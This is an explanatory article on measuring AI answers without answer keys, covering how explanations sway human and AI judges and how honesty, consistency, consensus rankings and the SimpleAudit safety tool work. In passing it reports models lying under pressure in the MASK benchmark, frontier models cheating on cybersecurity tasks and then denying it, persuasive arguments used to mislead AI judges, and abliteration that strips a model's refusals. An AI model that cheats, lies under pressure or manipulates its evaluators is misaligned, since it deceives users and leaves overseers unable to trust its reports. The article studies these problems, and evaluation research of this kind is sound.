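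Two-sided explanations and reasoning traces tied for the highest accuracy, at 60.4%. Readers of two-sided explanations rejected more wrong answers but also more right ones. Two-sided explanations are therefore the better choice when accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, as with drug doses, but perhaps not for homework.

### Why the effect depends on the task

Explanations helped much more in one of the experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Eighty people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, alongside AI answers that were right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answer agreed with it 62.5% of the time when it was right, and found the correct answer themselves 27.5% of the time when it was wrong. With explanations from ChatGPT-5, these figures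 rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. The second measure is stricter than rejecting a wrong answer, because the person also has to find the right one.

On visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel in a grid of shapes, explanations made no such difference. In one study, 27 people first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the answer, and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61 on a five-point scale) but rose to 3.81 when they saw the explanation.

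Perhaps verbal arguments are easier to verify than descriptions of visual patterns because readers can check each step against the question. But Cohen and colleagues also used different models for the two tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote the explanations of the puzzles, is older than ChatGPT-5, so better explanations from ChatGPT-5 could account for some of the difference. Earlier research is also mixed. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), some studies found that explanations and links to sources reduced overreliance on AI, although few people looked at the sources.

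The effect of an explanation probably also depends on what people already know. On the exam problems, people with no explanation could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, so an explanation could not make their judgments much worse. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) tested questions that people can answer without help. People rated a right and a wrong answer to each of 100 questions about everyday life, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer was "bedroom". GPT-4o wrote one argument for each answer and one against it. For "bedroom", the argument in favor was that bedrooms are private, and the argument against was that people often share them.

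Arguments in favour of an answer raised the ratings of wrong answers and lowered those of right ones. On questions about social situations, the average rating rose by 0.47 for wrong answers and fell by 0.26 for right ones. On general knowledge questions, it rose by 0.45 for wrong answers and fell by 0.44 for right ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues for something obvious, listeners start to doubt that it is obvious.

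The explanations therefore made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. On the social questions, the gap between their average ratings shrank from 1.76 points to 1.03 with arguments in favour and to 0.97 with arguments on both sides. On general knowledge, it shrank from 1.94 to 1.05 with arguments in favour and to 1.46 with arguments on both sides. The opposite happened on the exam problems, so two-sided explanations don't solve the problem in general.

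The ratings without explanations came from an earlier study with other participants, which may account for some of the changes. All the shifts in ratings were statistically significant except the one caused by arguments in favour on the social questions, which just missed significance (p = 0.069). Even so, when plausibility ratings are used as benchmark labels, a label partly reflects the AI's argument if annotators see that argument before rating the answer. It would be safer to collect one rating before showing the argument and another after.

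### AI judges accept more of everything

Benchmark builders increasingly use AI judges in place of people. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* introduced JUPE, a benchmark that tests whether explanations sway judges that process both images and text. The researchers gave 14 such judges 180 questions about medical images, charts and other pictures, each with an answer from GPT-5.4 mini (84 right, 96 wrong). For each question, they varied only the explanation accompanying the answer. The judges had no answer key.

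Three kinds of explanation supported the answer: a plain justification, step-by-step reasoning, and deliberately persuasive arguments that used 41 techniques, including flattery and threats. There were also two controls. One was generic text about important visual details that would suit any picture, and the other was an explanation borrowed from a different question on a similar subject. These are the averages for the 14 judges:

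| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Generic text | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| From another question | 74.5% | 54.0% |

With a supporting explanation, the judges rejected only about 29% of the wrong answers, down from 42.4%. Their overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. Accuracy greatly understates the harm because the judges also accepted more of the right answers. With plain justifications, the average judge wrongly accepted about 12 more of the 96 wrong answers but correctly accepted about 9 more of the 84 right ones, for a net loss of only 3 correct judgments in 180.

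Supporting explanations led the judges to accept even some wrong answers they had confidently rejected. Of the wrong answers they called "definitely incorrect" with no explanation, they accepted 36% to 39% once a supporting explanation was attached. Some verdicts would change between runs anyway, but the judges accepted only 10% with generic text instead.

#### Separating the threshold from the ability to discriminate

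A judge can accept more wrong answers for two reasons. It may have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or it may have lowered its standard for accepting any answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the two. It models the judge as scoring how correct each answer seems and accepting every answer that scores above a threshold. In this model, the scores of right and wrong answers form two overlapping bell curves.

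Let CRR be the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and IRR the share of right answers that it rejects. Then:

d′ = z(CRR) − z(IRR)

c = ½ × [z(CRR) + z(IRR)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The first measure, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. It is 0 if the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones at all. The second, c, is the position of the threshold, and a lower value means the judge accepts answers more readily.

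With no explanation, the judge Gemma 3-12B rejected 46.9% of wrong answers and 28.6% of right ones. The z values are −0.08 and −0.57, so d′ is 0.49 and c is −0.32. With plain justifications, it rejected 21.9% of wrong answers and 10.7% of right ones. The z values are −0.78 and −1.24, so d′ is 0.47 and c is −1.01. Its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) hardly changed, but its threshold for accepting an answer (c) dropped a lot.

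The average over all the judges shows the same pattern. Supporting explanations lowered c by 0.39 to 0.45, and it fell for 12 of the 14 judges. The average change in d′ was between +0.04 and +0.09, with confidence intervals that included zero. Discrimination may still have changed, since the interval for plain justifications runs from −0.16 to +0.26, and d′ rose for about half of the judges and fell for the others. The method also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. JUPE's data could be used to check this assumption, because its judges chose from four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct".

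The same formulas give different results for people when applied to the rates from the exam problems. Their d′ was 0.19 with no explanation, 0.46 with one-sided explanations, 0.57 with traces and 0.54 with two-sided explanations. Their threshold fell from −0.18 to about −0.4 with traces and one-sided explanations, but barely changed with two-sided ones (−0.19). On these figures, two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as traces did, without making them more inclined to say yes. The samples are small, so chance could explain the differences in d′.

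#### What the controls rule out

The judges were responding to whether the text supported the particular answer, not just to the presence of an explanation. Generic text made them slightly stricter (c rose by 0.08), and explanations from another question made all 14 judges much stricter, including towards right answers.

Plain justifications misled the judges as much as deliberately persuasive arguments did. Across the 41 techniques, the persuasiveness of the language did not correlate with the increase in wrong answers the judges accepted. Filtering out flattery and threats would therefore do little to protect a judge.

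Ignorance doesn't fully explain the problem either. The researchers tested 70 easy questions with deliberately wrong answers. The judges could answer 93% of these questions correctly themselves, but persuasive explanations still reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. Because this set contains no right answers, it can't show whether the judges became more willing to accept any answer or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

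Two judges did not lower their thresholds for accepting answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly stricter by almost the same amount with every supporting explanation and with generic text, so whether the text supported the answer seems to have made little difference. GPT-5.6 Luna got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and its rejection of wrong answers rose from 28.1% to 38.5% with plain justifications. However, it started close to chance (d′ of about 0.17), and generic text also improved its performance. On a separate set of images, explanations made GPT-5.6 Luna more likely to accept wrong answers.

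The researchers ran each judge at its lowest available reasoning setting. That was "low" for Gemini 3.1 Pro, "minimal" for the other Gemini models, and off for the GPT models, which might partly explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro was harder to sway. Asking judges to reason before giving a verdict did not remove the effect, though, and newer models are now available.

Telling the judge to be conservative about accepting answers was the most effective of five simple remedies. It raised the rate at which Gemma 3-12B rejected wrong answers by 22.7 points, more than offsetting the effect of the explanations, but lowered the rate for another judge, InternVL3.5-8B, by 1 point. A company would have to test the instruction on its own judge before relying on it.

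### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

A changed threshold can also make a judge look better. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested text-only judges on 500 questions from each of several datasets, with and without the reasoning of the model that had answered. They concluded that weak judges tend to be misled by the reasoning, while strong ones can sometimes use it to find mistakes. Their percentages are shares of all 500 answers, so it is easy to convert them into counts:

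| Judge and questions | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, factual questions | 191 → 329 of 384 | 98 → 111 of 116 | 58.2% → 33.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics | 12 → 26 of 30 | 358 → 469 of 470 | 75.2% → 94.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, factual questions | 110 → 29 of 384 | 105 → 65 of 116 | 75.8% → 84.0% |

In each cell, the first number is without the reasoning and the second is with it. With the reasoning, Qwen3-8B, a small model, accepted far more answers in both datasets. Its accuracy fell sharply on the factual questions, where most answers were wrong, and rose sharply in mathematics, where most were right. The rise does not by itself show better judgment, because a judge that accepted every mathematics answer would have scored 94.0%.

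Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted far fewer wrong answers once it could see the reasoning, but it also rejected 51 of the 116 right answers, up from 11. Its d′ was about 1.9 without the reasoning and 1.6 with it, so there is no sign that it became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It became stricter, which helps when three-quarters of the answers are wrong. Tu and colleagues also found that reasoning from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, made all of the judges more likely to accept wrong answers.

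A benchmark that tests explanations should therefore report the rates at which people or judges accept right answers and wrong answers, with and without the explanation. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* makes a similar recommendation and adds d′ and c, which readers can calculate from the two rates. The benchmark should also report how many right and wrong answers it tested, because a rate based on 30 wrong answers is much less certain than one based on 384.

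Separate rates also let users work out what to expect when their own system is right more or less often than the one tested. On the exam problems, traces and two-sided explanations tied when half of the answers were right. If 90% had been right and people had behaved the same way, they would have judged about 73% of answers correctly with traces and 66% with two-sided explanations. These are only rough estimates, because people would probably accept more answers from such a reliable system. Tung and colleagues' benchmark leaves out wrong predictions, so it can provide only one of the two rates.

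## Can consistency or agreement between models replace labels?

Some benchmarks compare answers with one another instead of judging whether each one is right. This measures consistency if the answers come from one model and agreement if they come from several. Both measures are cheap because neither needs an answer key, but both give high scores to answers that repeat the same mistake.

### What an inconsistency proves

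A tester can look for inconsistency by rephrasing a question, asking it many times, or asking several questions whose answers are logically linked. For example, if a model answers "yes" to both "Is the Danube longer than the Rhine?" and "Is the Rhine longer than the Danube?", at least one of those answers must be wrong, and the tester can tell this without knowing the length of either river.

Contradictions therefore set a minimum for the error rate. If a model contradicts itself on 20 of 100 linked pairs, at least 20 of its 200 answers are wrong, or 10%. If it answers one question 100 times and its most common answer appears 70 times, at least 30 of the answers are wrong, because only one answer can be right. (Neither calculation works for open-ended requests such as "write a poem", where two different responses can both be good.)

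A model can answer consistently and still make any number of errors. A model that has learned that the Rhine is longer will answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. These answers are consistent but both wrong, and the model may make the same mistake in every wording and on every run. The value of a high consistency score therefore depends on the kind of mistakes the model makes. Repeating questions reveals random errors, which vary from run to run, but not misconceptions.

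A model that always gave the same wrong answers would get full marks for consistency but would fail a test with an answer key. One such test is Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often models get easy questions right every time. The leading model scores 92.4%, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

*ReasonerRank* (Zhang, Yuan et al., 2025) applies the idea to reasoning as well as answers. Each model gives an answer, a multi-step explanation and supporting evidence, and software scores how well these fit together and follow the instructions. The method then builds a consensus answer from the models that seem most reliable and uses it to refine the ranking. It outperformed majority voting and other rankings made without labels. But a coherent argument can start from a false premise, and if the models that seem most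 reliable share a misconception, the consensus answer will contain it.

### MASK: does a model change its answer under pressure?

Consistency is a more natural measure of honesty than of accuracy. Someone who sincerely believes a falsehood is mistaken but honest, while someone who gives a customer a different answer from the one they give in private is probably lying. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, turned this into a test for language models. It has 1,500 examples, each about a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). It works as follows:

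1. Give the model a task that creates a reason to state a falsehood, such as writing a press statement for a client whom the truth would embarrass.
2. Ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms. If it is a yes-or-no fact, ask two more questions about related details.
3. Have an AI judge work out which answer, if any, each response commits to.
4. If the neutral answers are consistent, treat them as the model's belief. Count a lie if the statement made under pressure contradicts that belief.

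MASK's honesty score is the share of examples in which the model doesn't lie. MASK uses the true answers, such as the actual poverty rate, only for a separate accuracy score.

To check the procedure, Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand. The automatic verdicts matched 86.4% of their labels, leaving about 20 mismatches. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, in a way meant to remove the pressure. Excluding evasive answers, its replies matched MASK's verdicts in 83.6% of cases. This second check is less independent than it looks, because MASK's verdicts already rely on the model's answers to neutral questions, and the check only adds another question asked without pressure.

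#### What the stated belief stands for

MASK uses a model's answer to a neutral prompt as a proxy for what the model believes. This assumes that the model states its beliefs accurately when the prompt doesn't pressure it to lie. If a developer trained a model to call a dangerous product safe in every setting, its neutral and pressured answers would match, and MASK would count them as honest. A high score therefore supports the claim that the tested pressures rarely changed the model's answers, which is narrower than the claim that the model is honest.

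There is some evidence that asking a model directly doesn't always work. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked. Whether they were lying or failed to recognise what they had done as cheating, their answers were unreliable. Models probably have less incentive to conceal information about poverty rates.

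*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that one of MASK's six types of example has no neutral questions because the model's instructions already contain the facts. For these examples, the "belief" is what the instructions state.

MASK also counts evasive answers as not lying. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases, the lowest rate among the ten models that Ren and colleagues list, so its honesty score was 73.4%. But no model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have evaded the question or lacked a consistent belief at least 27% of the time. In a forum discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, someone replying on the benchmark's behalf defended the rule by arguing that a model that always evades tells no outright lies. The rule is reasonable for measuring lying, but users who want to know how often a model will tell them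 the truth need the rate of explicit honesty.

A model without a consistent belief can't lie by MASK's definition either, which complicates comparisons between small and large models. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Larger models also gave consistent neutral answers more often, so they had more beliefs to contradict. This could explain part of the drop in honesty, although the researchers report similar results in the forum reply after leaving out the examples without a belief.

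#### Recent scores

MASK scores have risen a lot since March 2025. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's April 2026 summary of results, gives honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview lied in fewer than 5% of cases, compared with 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Some of the gain may come from the test's age. According to Scale Labs, whose parent company helped build MASK, people wrote the pressure prompts to trip up specific models from 2024, including versions of Gemini 1.5, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Those prompts may work less well on newer models, even if the newer models would give in to newer kinds of pressure. Progress has also been uneven. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions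 to assert claims it knew to be false.

### Ranking models by one another's judgements

*Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues, 2024) builds a ranking method on the intuition that an expert and a competent amateur can usually both spot a novice. Each of three models judges the other two, for example by how closely their answers match its own, and the method ranks a model last if both others vote against it. In the paper's example, the models get 80%, 60% and 40% of five questions right. The weakest model matches the strongest on two answers and the middle one on only one. The other two match each other more often, so both vote against the weakest.

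Dhurandhar and colleagues prove that the vote will always identify the worst model if

a_k < a_i + a_j − 1 − m

where a_k is the worst model's accuracy, a_i and a_j are the accuracies of the other two, and m is the largest share of questions on which two models give the same wrong answer. With accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the guarantee holds only if m is below 0.1. The method can also work without the guarantee, as it does in the illustration, where 0.4 is not less than 0.8 + 0.6 − 1. Dhurandhar and colleagues expected m to be small because a long answer can go wrong in many ways. A multiple-choice question with four options leaves only three.

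#### EigenBench's weighted consensus

Agreement is especially tempting for qualities such as kindness, for which no answer key could exist. Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, have a group of models judge one another against a "constitution", a written list of criteria. Two models respond to the same scenario, often a question from the forum Reddit, without knowing the criteria. A third model reads the constitution, comments on each response and picks the better one, without knowing which models wrote them. From thousands of such choices, EigenBench estimates T_ij, the probability that judge i would pick model j's response as the best in the group. Each model's score t is then

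t_j = Σ t_i × T_ij

summed over all the judges i. A judge's opinion counts for more if the judge itself has a high score. This looks circular, but only one set of scores that add up to 1 satisfies the equation. One way to picture it is that each judge hands over its job to whichever model it thinks responded best. A model's score is the share of the time that it would spend as judge in the long run.

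The weighting assumes that models that fit the constitution better are also better judges of it. Chang and colleagues think this is probably true of kindness but may not be of plain speaking, and a vague writer can still recognise a clear sentence.

EigenBench also checks its judges for consistency by showing them each pair of responses in both orders. If a judge prefers a different response when the order changes, EigenBench records a tie. This check matters for small models such as GPT-4.1 Nano, which chose whichever response came first in 42% of pairs, and still did so in 24% after commenting on each response separately.

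#### How EigenBench compares with people

Chang and colleagues had seven people, some of them members of the research team, judge eight models for kindness. They measured the distance between two judges by adding up the differences between their scores for the eight models. The average distance was 0.3130 between a person and a model acting as a judge, and 0.3133 between two people. Chang and colleagues conclude that models approximate human judgements about as well as people approximate each other's.

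The second average includes each person's distance from themselves, which is always zero. Without these pairs it would be about 0.37, so the models were closer to the people than the people were to one another. But chance affected the human scores more, because each person made only about 400 judgements, roughly a tenth as many as each model, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that the models judged well.

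A distance of 0.31 is also not small, since EigenBench's own kindness scores are only about 0.19 away from a list that gives all eight models the same score. The result is good evidence that the models were no more unusual as judges than another person would be, but weak evidence that anyone, human or model, agreed on which models were kind.

#### How EigenBench did on questions with known answers

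The other check used GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Fifteen models judged one another's answers without the answer key, and Chang and colleagues compared the resulting ranking with the models' known accuracies. EigenBench put 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the right order, for a Kendall's tau of 0.77 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would produce).

Nearly all the mistakes were among the strong models. EigenBench correctly separated the top nine models from the bottom six and put 14 of the 15 pairs in the bottom group in the right order. Among the top nine, it got only 25 of 36 pairs right, or 69%, where guessing would get 50%. The model it ranked first was really fourth, and Kimi K2, which it ranked eighth, was really third. Consensus therefore identified weak models well but was not much use for choosing between strong ones, which is usually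 the harder and more valuable task.

### Estimating how reliable each judge is

EigenBench gives more weight to judges that score well as candidates. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, instead estimate each judge's reliability from its choices. In their model, the probability that judge k prefers model i to model j is

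σ(γ_k × (s_i − s_j))

where s is a model's quality, γ_k is the judge's sensitivity to differences in quality, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 50%. A computer finds the values of s and γ that best fit all the choices. The estimated γ was 3.5 for one judge, Kimi K2 Thinking, and 0.05 for another, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs. If two models differed in quality by 0.5, the first judge would prefer the better one 85% of the time and the second 51%, which is almost a coin toss.

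Xu and colleagues tested the method on 20 chatbots from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of responses. The rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.9955 with weighted judges and 0.9699 with equal weights. Three swaps between neighbouring models would produce the higher figure. This agreement is impressive, but the chatbots ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, so most were easy to tell apart. The weighted ranking moved GPT-4 from third place to first, which Xu and colleagues call a correction, but its score was only 0.003 higher than the runner-up's, with a margin of error of about 0.2.

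Xu and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation of the weights. The value of γ measures how well a judge's choices fit the estimated ranking, not how often the judge is right. If most judges prefer long answers, a judge that ignores length will fit the ranking badly and lose influence.

### Three judges and no answer key

An invented example shows why agreement can replace labels and how it fails. Three AI judges mark answers as right or wrong with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but nobody knows these accuracies. Each judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, and their errors are independent, so one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

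Two judges agree when both are correct or both are mistaken. For judges 1 and 2, the probability of this is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Let c = 2 × agreement − 1, which is 0 for judges who agree half the time and 1 for judges who always agree. The three pairs have c₁₂ = 0.48, c₁₃ = 0.32 and c₂₃ = 0.24.

Under these assumptions, each c equals (2a − 1) for one judge times (2a − 1) for the other, where a is a judge's accuracy. Multiplying two of the values and dividing by the third therefore isolates a single judge:

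(2a₁ − 1)² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃ = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

The square root is 0.8, so a₁ = 0.9, which is correct. The same method recovers 0.8 and 0.7 for the other judges without using labels.

Suppose instead that judges 2 and 3 share some errors, perhaps because they learned from similar data. Their accuracies are still 0.8 and 0.7, but they are now mistaken together on 15% of answers instead of 6%. They agree 80% of the time, so c₂₃ rises to 0.6, while the other two values stay the same. The formula now gives these estimates:

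| Judge | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when judges 2 and 3 share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

The best judge now looks like the worst because it disagrees with two judges that make the same mistakes. Collecting more answers would only make the wrong estimates more precise.

The three agreement rates don't reveal the problem, but a fourth judge can help. If all the judges' errors are independent, the products c₁₂ × c₃₄, c₁₃ × c₂₄ and c₁₄ × c₂₃ must be equal. With an independent fourth judge whose accuracy is 0.75, the first two products are both 0.096 and the third is 0.24, so some judges must share errors. The products don't show whether those are judges 1 and 4 or judges 2 and 3. If all four judges had learned the same popular misconceptions, the products could still match, since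 the formula would be measuring how well each judge reproduces popular opinion.

### When can true rankings be recovered?

Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, worked out when AI judges' scores determine the true ranking of the models they judge. The table sets their results beside the conditions for the three-judge formula and for Xu and colleagues' method:

| Available data | What it can reveal | Conditions |
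|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong verdicts from three judges on the same answers | Each judge's accuracy | Errors are independent and equally common on right and wrong answers. The judges are better than chance. |
| Right-or-wrong verdicts from one judge | The order of the models | The judge has the same error rates for every model and accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. |
| Right-or-wrong verdicts from models that also compete | The order of the models | There are at least two judges and four models. Each judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones and has the same error rates for every model except itself. |
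| Choices between pairs of models | The order of the models | All the judges use one scale of quality and tend to prefer the better model. Their errors are independent. |
| Scores on three or more levels | In general, not even the order | Knowledge about the judge's mistakes can narrow down the possibilities. |

Each successful method has to assume that the judges tend to be right. Judges with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would agree with each other exactly as often as judges with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. A panel that always preferred the worse model would still produce a coherent ranking, but in reverse order.

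With right-or-wrong verdicts, even a poor judge can rank models correctly. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. It will accept 80% of the answers from a model that is right 80% of the time, and 70% from a model that is right 60% of the time. The order is correct, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10. Without labels, nobody would know the true gap, because a perfect judge would produce the same acceptance rates for models that were right 80% and 70% of the time.

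The ranking fails if the judge treats the models differently. If the weaker model's persuasive explanations led the judge to accept 70% of its wrong answers, 82% of its answers would pass and it would rank above the stronger model. We have good reason to expect this, since the previous section showed that supporting explanations made most AI judges more likely to accept wrong answers. Judges may also favour models from their own company, so Vossler and colleagues don't let a judge score models from its own family.

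Adding a third score level breaks even the ranking. Imagine that a judge gives two models the following scores on 100 answers each:

| Model | Poor (1) | Fair (2) | Good (3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 | 20 | 2.00 |
| B | 30 | 35 | 35 | 2.05 |

If the judge is always right, B is better. But if it rates half of all poor answers as fair, then A really has 40 poor answers, 40 fair and 20 good, for an average of 1.80, while B has 60, 5 and 35, for an average of 1.75, so A is better. The judge's scores are the same in both cases, so we couldn't tell which model is better even with infinitely many answers. This problem is common because many benchmarks use scales with five or ten levels. Vossler and colleagues recommend trying several plausible assumptions about the judge and reporting how much the ranking changes.

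### How often do language models share errors?

The ranking methods mostly handle shared errors by assumption. Xu and colleagues leave them to future work. Vossler and colleagues expect judges' scores to be correlated in practice, but omit this correlation from their statistical model for simplicity. Their results for a single judge don't require judges to be independent, but any method that weights judges by how well they agree does.

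The effect of supporting explanations on AI judges suggests that their errors are far from independent. One convincing but wrong answer could mislead most of a panel, even if the judges came from several companies. The experiments show that judges err in the same direction, but they do not show how often judges are wrong about the same answers.

EigenBench's ranking errors on GPQA may be another sign that related models reinforce one another's mistakes. It placed Kimi K2, with a known accuracy of 76%, just below Llama 4 Scout, with 57%. The group included three other Llama models but no other model from Kimi K2's family. If models from one family tend to choose the same wrong options, their agreement will support those wrong answers. Another possible explanation is that the known accuracies came from an online leaderboard, and the models may have done better or worse in the experiment itself.

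Chang and colleagues also deliberately created shared errors. They instructed copies of one model to use the word "plebeian" in their responses and to prefer responses that contained it. The copies' scores rose rapidly as their number grew from one to five, though the order of the three ordinary models hardly changed. The copies did not always follow the instruction, and Chang and colleagues expect that copies that followed it more reliably would dominate the ranking once they were in the majority.

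Measuring shared errors directly requires some labelled questions. A researcher can take the multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and count how often they chose the same wrong option. If each question has three equally tempting wrong options, independent models would match about a third of the time. A higher rate doesn't prove that the models copied each other or learned from the same data, because some wrong options fool everyone, but it would still distort the three-judge formula. Xu and colleagues recommend choosing judges from several model families. That should reduce mistakes specific to one family, but not misconceptions that every family has picked up from the same public text.

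## How can a score be checked when there are no labels at all?

Measuring how often models share errors requires some labelled questions, and a Norwegian public agency choosing a chatbot may have none. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) point out that NorEval, a collection of 24 Norwegian test datasets, doesn't cover safety, and that LinguaSafe, a safety benchmark in twelve languages, doesn't include Norwegian. They built a tool called SimpleAudit to compare models in this situation. They had no right answers to compare its scores with, so they checked whether the scores respond to a known difference in safety, depend mainly on the model being tested, and settle as the test is repeated.

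A score that passes all three checks has what Gautam and colleagues call instrumental validity, meaning it responds to the tested model and not to noise or the testing apparatus. This is weaker than construct validity. A bathroom scale would pass the same checks, but its readings don't tell you how fit someone is. Gautam and colleagues say their checks do not prove that the score reflects real-world safety in Norwegian public services, which the agency's own experts have to judge.

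### How SimpleAudit scores a model

SimpleAudit uses three language models. The target is the model being tested, the auditor plays the user, and the judge grades the conversation. A test runs as follows:

1. Take a scenario that describes something that could go wrong, for example in healthcare or public services.
2. Have the auditor question the target over several turns.
3. Have the judge read the conversation and give it a grade s, from 0 for the most severe failure to 4 for the safest result.
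4. Repeat for all N scenarios and calculate the score.

Score = 100 / (4N) × Σ s

The score runs from 0 to 100, and higher is safer. SimpleAudit also reports the critical rate, the share of scenarios graded 0, because an average can hide severe failures. Suppose one model gets a 3 on all eight scenarios, and another gets a 4 on six and a 0 on two. Both score 75, but their critical rates are 0% and 25%.

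A score applies only to the combination of scenarios, grading rules, auditor, judge and settings that produced it. If any of these changes, the new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones.

### Removing a model's refusals

To create models with a known difference in safety, Gautam and colleagues used abliteration, which finds the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing a request and erases it from the model. They abliterated three Qwen3.5 models, with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They then ran the original and abliterated versions ten times each on eight Norwegian scenarios.

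They measured the separation with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen run of the original model scores higher than a randomly chosen run of the abliterated one. AUROC is 0.5 if the scores separate the two versions no better than chance, and 1 if every original run scores higher than every abliterated run. Ten runs of each version make 100 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.98 means that the original run scored higher in 98 of them.

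With a 122-billion-parameter model as both auditor and judge, the AUROC was 1.00, 0.98 and 1.00 for the three sizes. When the 35-billion-parameter model filled one or both roles, the lowest AUROC was 0.89, although its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.71 to 1.00.

Passing this check is weaker evidence for the score than failing it would have been against it. AUROC depends only on which score is higher, so it can be 1.00 whether the gap is 5 points or 50. An agency will usually compare two ordinary models that both refuse most dangerous requests, and the difference between them may be far smaller than the effect of removing refusals.

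The contrast also covers only refusals, as Gautam and colleagues acknowledge. A program that gave points for the phrase "I can't help with that" would probably pass too, and it would give top marks to a chatbot that refused to tell residents when the library opens. Gautam and colleagues suggest next trying the checks on deliberately bad scoring methods, and this program would be a good one to include.

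A graded contrast would say more about small differences. TOWER's developers used one when they corrupted between 0% and 100% of their training examples. For language models, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, describe a method that could serve the same purpose. They blend a deliberately flawed model with the original it came from:

blended weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × flawed weights

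They do this to undo side effects of the training, but adjusting q could also change a model in small steps. A researcher could blend an original model with its abliterated version at q = 0.1, 0.2 and so on, measure how often each blend refuses, and find the smallest change that SimpleAudit reliably detects.

Modifying a model can also have side effects on the quality of its answers. Wang and colleagues examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden decision rule, and found their general chat quality had dropped to 86% of the original's. Gautam and colleagues treat their original and abliterated models as equally capable, but if abliteration also made the answers less coherent, the judge might have given them lower scores for that.

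### How much of the score comes from the tested model?

A score could separate the two versions and still depend heavily on who asks and who grades. Gautam and colleagues therefore ran many combinations of target, auditor and judge, and worked out how much each role contributed to the variation in scores. They report partial η² (eta squared):

partial η² = variation due to the role / (variation due to the role + leftover variation)

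The values were 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge, which add up to 1.05. They don't have to add up to 1 because each calculation leaves out the other two roles, so the three values are fractions of different totals. Setting the leftover variation at 100 units makes it possible to work backwards to approximate shares of a single total:

| Source | Units of variation | Partial η² | Share of all variation |
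|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 107 | 107 / 207 = 0.52 | 38% |
| Auditor | 40 | 40 / 140 = 0.28 | 14% |
| Judge | 33 | 33 / 133 = 0.25 | 12% |
| Leftover | 100 | | 36% |

The target therefore mattered more than the auditor and judge combined, but it accounted for well under half of the variation.

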